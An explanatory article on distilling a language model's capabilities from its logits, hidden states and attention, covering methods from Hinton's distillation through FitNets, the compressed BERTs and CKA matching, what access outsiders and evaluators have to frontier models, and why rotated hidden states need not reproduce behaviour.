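# Copying an AI model's capabilities from its hidden states and internal features

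## What a model reveals at each level of access, and what it means to copy a capability

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on signals that another model, the teacher, produces. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also distill a model without permission to get capabilities that someone else paid to develop. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its Claude models using only the text of Claude's replies.

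Before a language model produces a word, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. A student model can learn from these values as well as from the text, if its trainer can access them. How much that would help someone copy a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day), if at all, depends first on what the values are and who can see them.

### One sentence through a transformer

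Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Given the words "The cat sat on the", the model splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (five of them here), and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each. In Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model whose weights Meta has published, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. Every layer updates all five vectors. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. By the top of the stack, the hidden state of the final "the" holds the information the model uses to predict the next word and has little to do with the word "the" itself.

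Tokens affect one another through attention. For each token, a component called an attention head computes a set of weights, summing to one, over that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. For the final "the", one head might put 0.6 on "sat", 0.3 on "on" and the remaining 0.1 on the other three tokens. The full table of these weights, five rows by five columns here, is an attention map. Llama 3 8B computes 32 such maps in every layer.

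After the last layer, a single matrix turns the final hidden state into logits, one score for each possible next token. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks a token, probably "mat". A reader of the text sees only that token.

Two more signals take extra work. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input number changes slightly. For example, it can measure how much the logit for "mat" would rise after a small change to the seventh number in the starting vector for "cat". The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives. Computing it means working backwards through the model, which normally requires the weights, the learned numbers (eight billion in this case) that determine what each layer does.

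The other signal comes from a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which someone has to train on the teacher's hidden states. It rewrites a hidden state as a few active entries, called SAE features, from a large learned dictionary. The hidden state for "cat" might become one feature that tends to be active on pets, another that tends to be active on the subjects of sentences, and a few dozen more. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, like SAE features because they are often easier to name than the raw numbers in a hidden state.

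### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A student model trained on the text "the cat sat on the mat" learns only that "mat" came next. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean instead trained students on the teacher's whole probability distribution, reasoning that the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. If the teacher gives "sofa" a much higher probability than "moon", the student can learn something about where cats sit that it couldn't learn from "mat" alone.

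The trouble is that unlikely answers often have probabilities so small that they hardly affect training. So Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i. T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities and a higher T flattens them. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens:

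| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Student's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mat | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 4 |
| sofa | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0 |
| moon | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 2 |

This student has the right favourite and the other two the wrong way round. If the training text contains only the word "mat", the mistake does not show up at all: teacher and student both give "mat" a probability of 0.867, so both have the same loss on it (−ln 0.867, or 0.143). The logit-distillation loss does pick it up. It compares the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when they are identical:

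$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i(T)\,\ln\frac{p_i(T)}{q_i(T)}$$

with p for the teacher and q for the student. At T = 1 the "mat" term vanishes and the other two give (0.117 − 0.016) × 2, about 0.20. At T = 2 the result is 4 × (0.245 − 0.090) × 1, about 0.62. Raising the temperature has roughly tripled the penalty for confusing sofas with moons.

The loss is multiplied by T² because dividing the logits by T shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T². This correction lets the trainer combine the loss with the ordinary loss on correct answers, as Hinton and colleagues did, without reweighting the two whenever T changes. They also showed that at very high temperatures the loss becomes the squared difference between the two sets of logits, provided each set has a mean of zero. Logit distillation then directly matches one list of numbers to another, as most hidden-state methods do.

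Their speech-recognition experiment gives an early indication of how much a richer training signal helps. A network trained with ordinary labels on 3% of the data classified 44.5% of test frames (short slices of audio) correctly. Trained with the teacher's probabilities on the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained with ordinary labels on all the data. The teacher had itself learned from all the data, and its probabilities passed on most of the benefit to the student through only 3% of the examples.

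A language model's loss adds up over every position, so a reply of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 distributions. A copier who gets only text can estimate a distribution by sending the same prompt repeatedly, but this is slow. In the example above, "moon" turns up about once in 63 tries, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of similarly unlikely tokens.

### The levels of access

The table orders the signals roughly from what anyone can buy to what companies guard most closely. The last column covers closed frontier models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

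| Level | What it contains | Who has it in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | The chosen tokens | Customers |
| Top log-probabilities | The logarithms of the probabilities of a few leading candidates | Customers of some interfaces |
| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Company staff |
| Embeddings | One vector for a whole input | Customers of embedding services, usually from a separate model |
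| Hidden states and attention maps | Vectors for every token at every layer, and the attention weights | Company staff, and at least one outside assessor |
| SAE features | Hidden states rewritten as a few dictionary entries | Whoever has the hidden states and trains an SAE |
| Gradients | How outputs respond to small changes | Whoever can run the model backwards |
| Weights | The model itself | Company staff, under controls |

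The rows are only roughly ordered by how much they reveal. Embeddings are in the middle, but they come from an encoder that is usually a separate product from the chat model, so they may reveal little about the chat model. Weights are at the bottom because anyone who has them can compute everything in the other rows. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, which is why research on copying internals relies so heavily on open models.

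Full logits are outputs, but they also reveal part of the model's internal state. One fixed matrix produces them from the final hidden state, so Llama 3's 128,256 logits are all linear combinations of the same 4,096 numbers. Someone who collects full logits on enough inputs can therefore work out the final hidden state up to a fixed linear transformation, though the layers below stay hidden.

Access to a model's text may or may not include its reasoning. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but providers often show customers only a summary of it or nothing at all. The raw chain of thought is also text, but it contains much more information about how the model reached its answer, and anyone copying the model from its answers alone lacks that information.

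### Who outside the companies can see in

Until recently, outside testers often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises this practice. Early in 2026, though, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This was much more access than customers get, but raw chains of thought are still text rather than hidden states.

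Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six people get company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information by default, including the architecture of its models, because evaluators also work with other companies, and architectural details are risky if they leak and seldom matter for judging risk. Staff can share these details after explicit internal approval. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists architecture among the things Anthropic can make METR cut from its publications,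 which is consistent with the team receiving some architectural details.

Neither account mentions hidden states or weights. If anything, the architecture rule suggests that the access excludes them, because a raw hidden state reveals the model's width and a full set reveals the number of layers. METR's team may well see results from Anthropic's interpretability tools, because its access closely follows the risk team's. But "employee-like" does not establish that the team can read a Claude model's activations, let alone take them away.

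OpenAI's programme does include internals for one of its four assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI dated November 16, 2026, names the four as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company may provide checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and source code, depending on what an assessment needs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will "analyze model internals", mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings go first to OpenAI's own researchers.

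The other three have narrower jobs. METR will sample text from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, gets selected models and training checkpoints, along with the tools and compute to test them. Its team of six will stay for four months under what Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Those terms leave open whether the team can read activations. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, working on devices that OpenAI provides. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Some safety researchers find the programme too restrictive. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces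 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Companies hold so much back partly because they fear helping competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So a copier needs only an account to get text from a closed frontier model, but probably has to be an insider, an intruder, or an assessor willing to break a contract to get its hidden states.

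### What counts as a copy

Someone who steals the weights has the model itself and needs no training, while everyone else has to build an imitation. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version of the problem. An attacker can send prompts x to a target model M and see only the outputs M(x), up to a query budget B. The attacker collects N pairs of prompt and output, then looks for the student M′ that minimizes the sum of the loss ℒ(M′(x), M(x)) over all the pairs. Access to internals changes little in this set-up. Each pair gains a third member, some internal signal h(x), and the loss gains a second term for how badly the student matches that signal.

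The copier may want only some of the teacher's abilities. Zhao and colleagues distinguish general extraction, which uses a broad range of prompts to reproduce a model's overall behaviour, from targeted extraction, which tries to copy one narrow ability. They consider it impractical to recover all the weights of a model with billions of parameters through queries.

A loss like this measures how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not how good the student is. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, while fidelity is the share on which the student gives the same answer as the teacher, right or wrong. Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One student also gets 80 right, but its 20 mistakes all fall on questions the teacher got right, so the two agree on only 60 questions and the student's fidelity is 60%. A second student gets only 75 right, but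 its fidelity is 93%, because the teacher also got those 75 right and the student gives the same wrong answer as the teacher on 18 others.

Which student is the better copy depends on its purpose. A company that wants a strong coding model would choose the more accurate student and would be happy to see it overtake the teacher. Zhao and colleagues cite an imitation attack by Xu and colleagues in which the students did surpass their teachers. Someone who wants to practise on a private copy to find inputs that make the original fail would choose the student whose answers match the teacher's more often. Accuracy is the relevant measure for the theft of capabilities. Papers on internal matching often report how close the student's hidden states come to the teacher's, which is even less direct evidence because it doesn't measure the student's answers.

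### What the copier may be short of

A copier has three budgets, and a method can save on one while overspending another.

The query budget is how many inputs, or tokens, the copier can have the teacher process. It is separate from training compute, since training on the same 10,000 saved replies ten times takes ten times as much compute as training on them once but no extra queries. The risk of detection grows with the number of queries, but also depends on how conspicuous they are. Ten thousand near-identical prompts from linked accounts may attract more attention than a larger number of varied ones. Copying internals carries a different kind of detection risk, because the copier has to get large files out of a company's systems rather than look like a customer.

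A company distilling its own model doesn't face the last of these problems, and the first only adds to its computing bill. Much of the research comes from this setting, so it tends to compare methods after equal amounts of training. If hidden states help the student learn in half the steps, that saves compute, but it may not reduce the number of queries needed. A thief with limited access needs to know the sample efficiency, which is how much the student improves for each example or token the teacher processes.

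The benefit of seeing a model's internals, over seeing only its outputs, can be measured as a ratio. If a student needs 100,000 teacher-processed examples to reach some score from outputs alone, and 10,000 once it can also match hidden states, access to the internals cuts the number of queries by a factor of ten. The ratio depends heavily on which outputs are used for comparison. If the baseline is plain text, the ratio includes gains that full logits would have provided anyway. A full-logit baseline isolates what hidden states add, but it assumes the copier already has something that customers of closed models cannot buy.

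## How a student is trained to match hidden states and attention

Training a student on a teacher's internals requires a loss that measures how far the student's hidden states or attention are from the teacher's. Logits are easy to compare because both models score the same list of tokens, but hidden states have no shared labels. The teacher's might have 4,096 numbers and the student's 1,024, and the teacher might have three times as many layers. Even if the sizes match, the seventh number in one model's hidden state has no particular connection to the seventh number in the other's. Researchers have spent more than a decade finding ways around these mismatches.

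### Hint training

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They worked with image classifiers and wanted students that were thinner than their teachers (fewer numbers per layer) but deeper. Such networks were hard to train at the time, so they gave the student a target halfway up, which they called a hint. Their procedure has four steps:

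1. Choose a hidden layer of the finished teacher, which supplies the hint, and a hidden layer of the student, the guided layer. Romero and colleagues usually took one near the middle of each network. A guided layer further up leaves the student less freedom, because more of its layers have to serve the imitation.
2. Put a learned map on top of the guided layer to convert the student's hidden state to the teacher's width.
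3. Train the map and the student's layers up to the guided layer, and nothing above them, to minimise the squared error.
4. Drop the map and train the whole student on outputs, using the correct labels and the teacher's softened probabilities.

The loss in the third step is

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h_T(x) - r(h_S(x)) \rVert^2$$

where h_T and h_S are the two hidden states for input x, and r is the learned map. In a transformer, r is usually one matrix that the trainer applies to every token. With widths of 1,024 and 4,096 it has about 4.2 million entries.

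On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a thin student had an error rate of 1.9% when trained on labels alone, 0.65% with logit distillation, and 0.51% with both logit distillation and hints. Most of the improvement therefore came from logit distillation. Hints had more effect on how deep a student could be. With a budget of about 30 million multiplications per image, training on labels failed beyond five layers and logit distillation failed beyond seven, while hint training worked with 13. Romero and colleagues concluded that the hint gives the student a better starting point for the last step of training.

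Some of that advantage has since disappeared, because a student today rarely needs a hint to be able to learn at all. Residual connections, which add each layer's result to its input, made very deep networks much easier to train from 2015 on, and every current language model has them.

### Two phases or one combined loss

Most later methods drop the separate phases and add everything up:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{logits}} + \beta\,L_{\text{hidden}}$$

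This is simpler to run than training in phases, where the student can drift away from the teacher's hidden states after the first phase. But someone has to choose α and β, and the terms can conflict. A small student may predict better if it stops imitating the parts of the teacher's internals that it lacks the capacity to reproduce.

Romero and colleagues tried joint training in FitNets, and the network failed to learn. This is weak evidence against the combined loss, because the middle layer's target in those trials was the correct class label, not the teacher's hidden state.

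In *MobileBERT*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) compressed Google's text encoder BERT and compared three schedules more fairly, giving each the same 240,000 extra training steps. The single combined loss reached 83.0% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 88.2 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Matching internals first and outputs afterwards reached 83.5% and 89.7. Matching the internals one layer at a time before the outputs did best, with 83.9% and 90.0. Their explanation is that the teacher's internal states may not be ideal for the student, so it benefits from a final period without them. These results cover one student design from 2020, and recent methods for larger language models mostly use the combined loss.

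The schedule doesn't affect the number of teacher queries as long as the training text is fixed. One pass through the teacher produces both the hidden states and the outputs, and a copier can save them and use them in any order.

### Length and direction

Suppose the teacher's hidden state for "cat" is (3, 4) and the student's, after the learned map, is (2.4, 3.2). The differences are 0.6 and 0.8, so the squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The two vectors point in the same direction, but the student's is 20% shorter. Dividing each vector by its own length (5 and 4) turns both into (0.6, 0.8), and the error falls to zero.

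Which number is the better guide depends on how much length matters. In GPT-2, Llama and most current language models, each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logits*, write the two updates in a layer as

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

where the MLP is the part of the layer that processes each token on its own. With so many additions, hidden states tend to get longer with depth. If the teacher's state has grown to (30, 40) in a late layer and the student's is again 20% too short, at (24, 32), the squared error is 100. Add the two layers together and the late one makes up 99% of the loss, although the student has made the same proportional mistake in both. Normalising the states first gives the layers equal weight.

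Normalising discards fairly little, because in the equations attention and the MLP both take a normalised copy of the state as input. Length still has some effect, since an addition of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. As a compromise, Sun and colleagues split the error for MobileBERT into a normalised part and a part for the states' overall statistics, which made training more stable. The original BERT normalises after each addition, so its hidden states can't build up in this way. That may be why some BERT methods worked with plain squared error.

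Papers use two names for nearly the same loss. The squared error between two normalised vectors equals twice their cosine distance (1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them).

### Attention transfer

*Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) trains a student to match a summary of the teacher's hidden state instead of the full state. The networks are image classifiers without attention heads, so "attention" here means something simpler than in a transformer. At each position in the image, a layer holds one number per channel. Squaring these numbers and adding them up gives a single number per position, and together these form a rough map of where the network responds most strongly. A teacher with two channels whose values are 3 and 4 at some position gets 25 there, and so does a student with one channel whose value is 5, so the student and teacher don't need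 the same number of channels.

They then normalised each map and compared teacher with student:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left\lVert \frac{Q_S^j}{\lVert Q_S^j\rVert_2} - \frac{Q_T^j}{\lVert Q_T^j\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

Q is a map written out as one long list, and j runs over the chosen pairs of layers. The paper stresses that training depends on the normalisation.

In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the student's error was 8.77% when trained without a teacher, 8.51% when it matched the teacher's full activations through a learned map, and 7.93% when it matched only the attention maps. Matching attention maps worked better than matching full activations for all four pairs of networks tested, even though an attention map contains far less information. A plausible reason is that a small student can imitate a summary of the activations but not the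 full activations. Logit distillation, which doesn't use the teacher's internal states, reduced the same student's error to 7.41%, though adding attention maps to it helped for the other three pairs.

### The compressed BERTs

In 2019 and 2020, several companies tried to shrink BERT, which Google had released in 2018. BERT-base has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as Llama 3 8B. It turns text into vectors for classifiers rather than writing replies. Most of the scores below come from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tasks. The scores are dated, but new work still starts from the loss functions developed then.

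In *Patient Knowledge Distillation for BERT Model Compression*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer student from a BERT teacher of the same width that had already been adapted to a particular task. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input and classifies the input from that marker's final hidden state. They trained the student to match only the marker's normalised hidden states, because matching every token would take more computation and might add noise. One version used teacher layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and another used layers 7 to 11. Neither used layer 12, which the output loss already covers. Compared with logit distillation, the evenly spaced version raised MNLI accuracy from 80.2% to 81.5% but lowered the score on a small paraphrase task from 86.2 to 85.0.

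Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, distilled BERT before adapting it to any task, so that the student could be used as generally as the teacher. They combined three losses: BERT's usual loss for predicting masked words, logit distillation, and a cosine loss that aligns the directions of the student's and teacher's hidden states. The student kept 97% of BERT's GLUE score with 40% fewer parameters. Removing the cosine loss lowered the GLUE score by 1.46 points, and removing logit distillation lowered it by 2.96. The largest drop, 3.69 points, came from starting the student with random weights instead of a copy of every second teacher layer. Someone who has the teacher's hidden states but not its weights could not copy those layers.

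Both of these students were as wide as their teacher. Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, returned to the learned map so that they could make the student narrower, with four layers and hidden states of 312 numbers. Student layer m learns from teacher layer 3m, with the loss

$$L_m = \text{MSE}(H^S_m W,\; H^T_{3m}) + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\text{MSE}(A^S_{m,i},\; A^T_{3m,i})$$

MSE is the mean squared error, H holds the hidden states of all the tokens, W is a learned 312 × 768 matrix, and A_i holds the raw scores of attention head i, before the softmax. Using the raw scores instead of the softmax outputs made training faster and gave better results. Similar losses are used for the starting vectors and the final outputs.

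Jiao and colleagues also tested which teacher layers to copy. Copying evenly spaced layers gave an average score of 75.6 on four tests, against 71.3 for the first four layers and about 70.9 for the last four. Most of the gap came from CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Dropping the attention loss lowered the average to 71.0, and dropping the hidden-state loss lowered it to 72.9. TinyBERT also relied on about 20 altered versions of each task example, and without them the average fell to 68.4. The teacher has to process all of those versions, so a copier limited to a small number of queries could not use the method unchanged.

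MobileBERT kept all 24 layers of a larger BERT but made each one much narrower. To compare every layer directly, without a learned map, Sun and colleagues trained a special version of the large BERT as the teacher. Its hidden states between layers had 512 numbers, the same as the student's, and both models had four attention heads per layer. On MNLI the student scored 81.1% with output distillation, 83.8% when it also matched hidden states, and 84.4% when it matched attention maps as well. An outsider copying a company's model can't redesign the teacher this way.

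Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, needed neither a learned map nor a special teacher. They matched only the last layer, and instead of hidden states they matched two tables of relations between tokens. One is the attention map. The other uses the values, the vectors that an attention head mixes together according to its attention weights:

$$R = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{VV^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

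V has one row for each token, and d is the number of entries in a row. For the five tokens of "The cat sat on the", one head in BERT-base has a 5 × 64 table of values, and one in a student half as wide has a 5 × 32 table. Multiplying either table by its own transpose gives a 5 × 5 table of how similar the tokens' values are. The loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's 5 × 5 table and the student's. The student can have any width and depth, but its last layer needs as many heads as the teacher's. Wang and colleagues compared six-layer students of equal size and found that MiniLM averaged 80.4, TinyBERT 79.1 and DistilBERT 75.2, while BERT scored 81.5.

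### Matching states of different widths with CKA

Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, apply a similar idea to the hidden states themselves. Their target was the learned map, which in their tests could do more harm than good when the student was much smaller than the teacher. They replaced it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same tokens relative to one another. The loss is

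$$L_{\text{CKA}} = 1 - \frac{\lVert H_T^\top H_S \rVert_F}{\sqrt{\lVert H_T^\top H_T \rVert_F\;\lVert H_S^\top H_S \rVert_F}}$$

Each H has one row per token, after subtracting the average row, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Take four tokens and two possible students:

| Token | Teacher | Two-number student | One-number student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 1 |
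| 2 | (−3, −4) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (−4, 3) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | (4, −3) | (0, −1) | 0 |

The two-number student has the teacher's arrangement, rotated and shrunk to a fifth of the size, and its loss is exactly zero. Its squared error without a map would be large. The one-number student can't distinguish tokens 3 and 4, and its loss is about 0.16.

CKA needs many tokens to be informative. With only two, subtracting the average always leaves two opposite vectors, so any student that gives the tokens different hidden states gets a perfect score. Dasgupta and Cohn therefore pool the products in the formula over several batches before calculating the loss. They add this loss to the logit distillation and ordinary language-modelling losses without weighting the three.

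### Comparing layers through the vocabulary

Another way to deal with unequal widths is to convert hidden states into a form that both models share. A language model's output matrix normally converts only the final layer's hidden state into logits, but it can also be applied to earlier layers. Interpretability researchers call this the logit lens. After "The cat sat on the", it might show a middle layer giving "mat" and "sofa" equal probabilities and a later layer giving "mat" a higher one.

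Gong and colleagues use this in a method called feature dynamics distillation. At evenly spaced layers, they minimise the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's lens readings. They add a second loss, the cosine distance between the teacher's and the student's changes in log-probability from one chosen layer to the next.

The second loss matters because the student never matches the teacher's readings exactly. If it did, the changes would match too. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" go from (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) to (0.54, 0.36, 0.10), while the student's go from (0.54, 0.36, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). The KL divergence is only about 0.004 at each layer, so the first loss is very small. But the teacher's probability for "mat" rises while the student's falls, and the cosine distance between the changes is 2, the largest possible.

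Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, also compare lens readings but object to the usual ways of measuring the difference. Squared error on hidden states treats all directions as equally important. An error of length 1 might change the probability of "mat" a lot or leave every prediction almost untouched, depending on where it points. They also criticise the ordinary KL divergence, which mainly penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. Their replacement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, m:

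$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

If the teacher gives an unlikely token a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.1, that token's own term in the ordinary KL divergence is slightly negative, about −0.005. KL therefore penalizes the mistake only through the probability it takes away from other tokens. In the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the same token adds about 0.032. The drawback is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the penalty for missing a token altogether, whereas the penalty under ordinary KL grows without bound. DistillLens uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence only for the intermediate layers and keeps a KL loss for the final output.

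Both methods depend on the output matrix giving meaningful results when applied to layers it was not trained on, and the results for the earliest layers may be only rough. Dhakal and colleagues pair layers at the same relative depth, so layer 2 of a 12-layer GPT-2 is trained to match layer 8 of a 48-layer one. Their teachers and students came from the same model family.

In *Multi-Aspect Knowledge Distillation for Language Model with Low-rank Factorization*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) match the queries, keys and values inside each attention head, arguing that an attention map shows only the result of combining queries with keys. They build the student by factorising the teacher's weight matrices. In *MTA*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) average hidden states over whole words in the lower layers and over phrases in the upper ones, because they expect upper layers to represent larger units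 of meaning. They then match the distances between these averages.

### What the teacher has to expose

The methods differ a great deal in what they ask of the teacher, as the table shows.

| Method | Internal signals from the teacher | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FitNets | One middle layer's states | A learned map |
| Attention transfer | One number per position at a few layers | None for width |
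| Patient distillation | One token's states at a few layers | Same width; student starts from BERT's own layers |
| DistilBERT | Hidden states | Same width; half the teacher's layers, copied |
| TinyBERT | Starting vectors, hidden states and raw attention scores at chosen layers | Same number of heads; a learned map |
| MobileBERT | Hidden states and attention maps at every layer | A specially built teacher; its input and output layers, copied |
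| MiniLM | Attention maps and values at the last layer | Same number of heads |
| CKA matching | Hidden states at evenly spaced layers | Same tokens in both models |
| Feature dynamics distillation and DistillLens | Hidden states at chosen layers | The teacher's output matrix; same vocabulary |

Most of these methods also use the teacher's output probabilities. Several use its weights, so they suit the model's owner. Someone who had stolen the weights would need distillation only to make the model cheaper to run.

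An outsider who gets hidden states without weights may not be able to choose which layers they come from. A leaked log might hold only the last layer, or only the states passed between two machines that each run part of the model. TinyBERT's results suggest that using the wrong layers can lower the student's score by several points, although MiniLM did well with the last layer alone. Attention maps may be even harder to get, because commonly used fast attention software never stores the complete map. Someone would have to run the teacher in a slower mode or recompute the maps from its queries and keys.

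Llama 3 8B's output matrix has about 525 million entries, but a copier could solve for it with ordinary linear algebra, given the final, normalised hidden states and the full logits for a few thousand sufficiently varied tokens.

Differences between tokenizers can cause more trouble. BERT splits "forecasted" into "forecast" and "ed", and a student that treats it as one token has no single hidden state to compare with either piece. The logit-lens methods also need the two vocabularies to match entry by entry. A copier who starts from an existing open model to save the cost of training from scratch also gets that model's tokenizer. Matching one vector per input, as patient distillation does, would avoid the problem. Averaging over whole words would also avoid it in principle, though Pham and colleagues designed their method for models that share a tokenizer.

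## Why matching a model's activations need not reproduce what it does

A hidden state affects the output only through the weights applied to it. A student model can therefore match the teacher's hidden states very closely, by some measures, and still produce nonsense because its own weights map those states to the wrong outputs.

### Hidden states have no natural coordinates

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (1, 0), and the next layer multiplies them by the weights (5, 2) and adds the results, giving 1 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 5. Now rotate both the state and the weights by 90 degrees. The state becomes (0, 1), the weights become (−2, 5), and the output is 0 × (−2) + 1 × 5, which is still 5. The two versions behave identically, yet the squared distance between their states is 2. Normalising the states doesn't reduce this distance, because both already have length 1. Their cosine distance is 1,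 the same as for two unrelated directions.

The general rule, for a hidden state h, a matrix W that reads it and any rotation Q, is

$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW$$

because Q times its transpose is the identity matrix. (Q may also include a reflection.)

A transformer's layers all add to the same hidden state, so they have to use the same rotation. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that the output stays exactly the same if one rotates the starting vectors, the matrices through which each layer reads and writes, and the output matrix together. This holds despite the normalisation between layers, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. For example, (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Its rotated version, (−4, 3), normalises to (−0.8, 0.6), which is (0.6, 0.8) rotated.

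Two operations complicate this slightly because they treat certain directions specially. Most models multiply each normalised entry by its own learned scale, and some older ones subtract the average entry first. One can move both operations into the neighbouring matrices before rotating, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For a model as wide as Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 numbers per state, a rotation has about 8.4 million free angles, so an enormous family of models can have different hidden states but identical outputs.

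Engineers already rotate language models to make them easier to run with 4-bit numbers, as in *QuaRot* (2024). A company could rotate a model it sells without any customer noticing, because the model would produce the same text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that attackers cannot recover a model's internal coordinates from its outputs alone. Someone who had stolen hidden states before and after a rotation would have two incompatible sets, and could line them up only if both included some of the same inputs.

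### Han's argument

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, concludes from this freedom that a model's capability belongs to its output function, the rule that takes an input to logits, and not to its hidden states. All the rotated versions of a model share one output function. Han uses "capability" narrowly, for whatever one can calculate from next-token predictions, and sorts distillation losses into three families by how they deal with coordinates:

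| Family | Treatment of coordinates | Examples | Does it transfer capability on its own, according to Han? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relational | Ignores them and compares how tokens are arranged relative to one another | CKA matching | No |
| Align, then match | Converts the student's states to the teacher's coordinates | FitNets, TinyBERT | Only under some conditions |
| Logit | Never looks at hidden states | Hinton and colleagues' distillation | Yes |

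The table omits squared error and cosine distance computed without a learned map because Han considers using them a mistake. Both penalise rotations that don't change the model's behaviour. Han took hidden states from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 896 numbers per state, and rotated them step by step. The squared distance from the originals rose from zero to about 700,000 per input, while the CKA loss stayed at zero.

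CKA has the opposite weakness, because it ignores rotations that change the output. In the two-number example, a student with the rotated state (0, 1) and the unrotated weights (5, 2) outputs 2 instead of 5, and CKA cannot detect the mistake. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues had already warned in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) that this makes CKA unsuitable as an objective for fitting one network's states to another's. The logit-lens losses, which don't fit neatly into any of Han's families, avoid the problem because they compare states only after an output matrix has turned them into token scores.

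### Rebuilding a damaged model

Han's main experiment uses Qwen2.5-0.5B as the teacher. To make the student, Han copied the teacher and replaced the weights of all 24 layers with random numbers, but kept the matrix that the model uses for both its starting vectors and its logits. Han then trained the student with the CKA loss, the logit loss or both.

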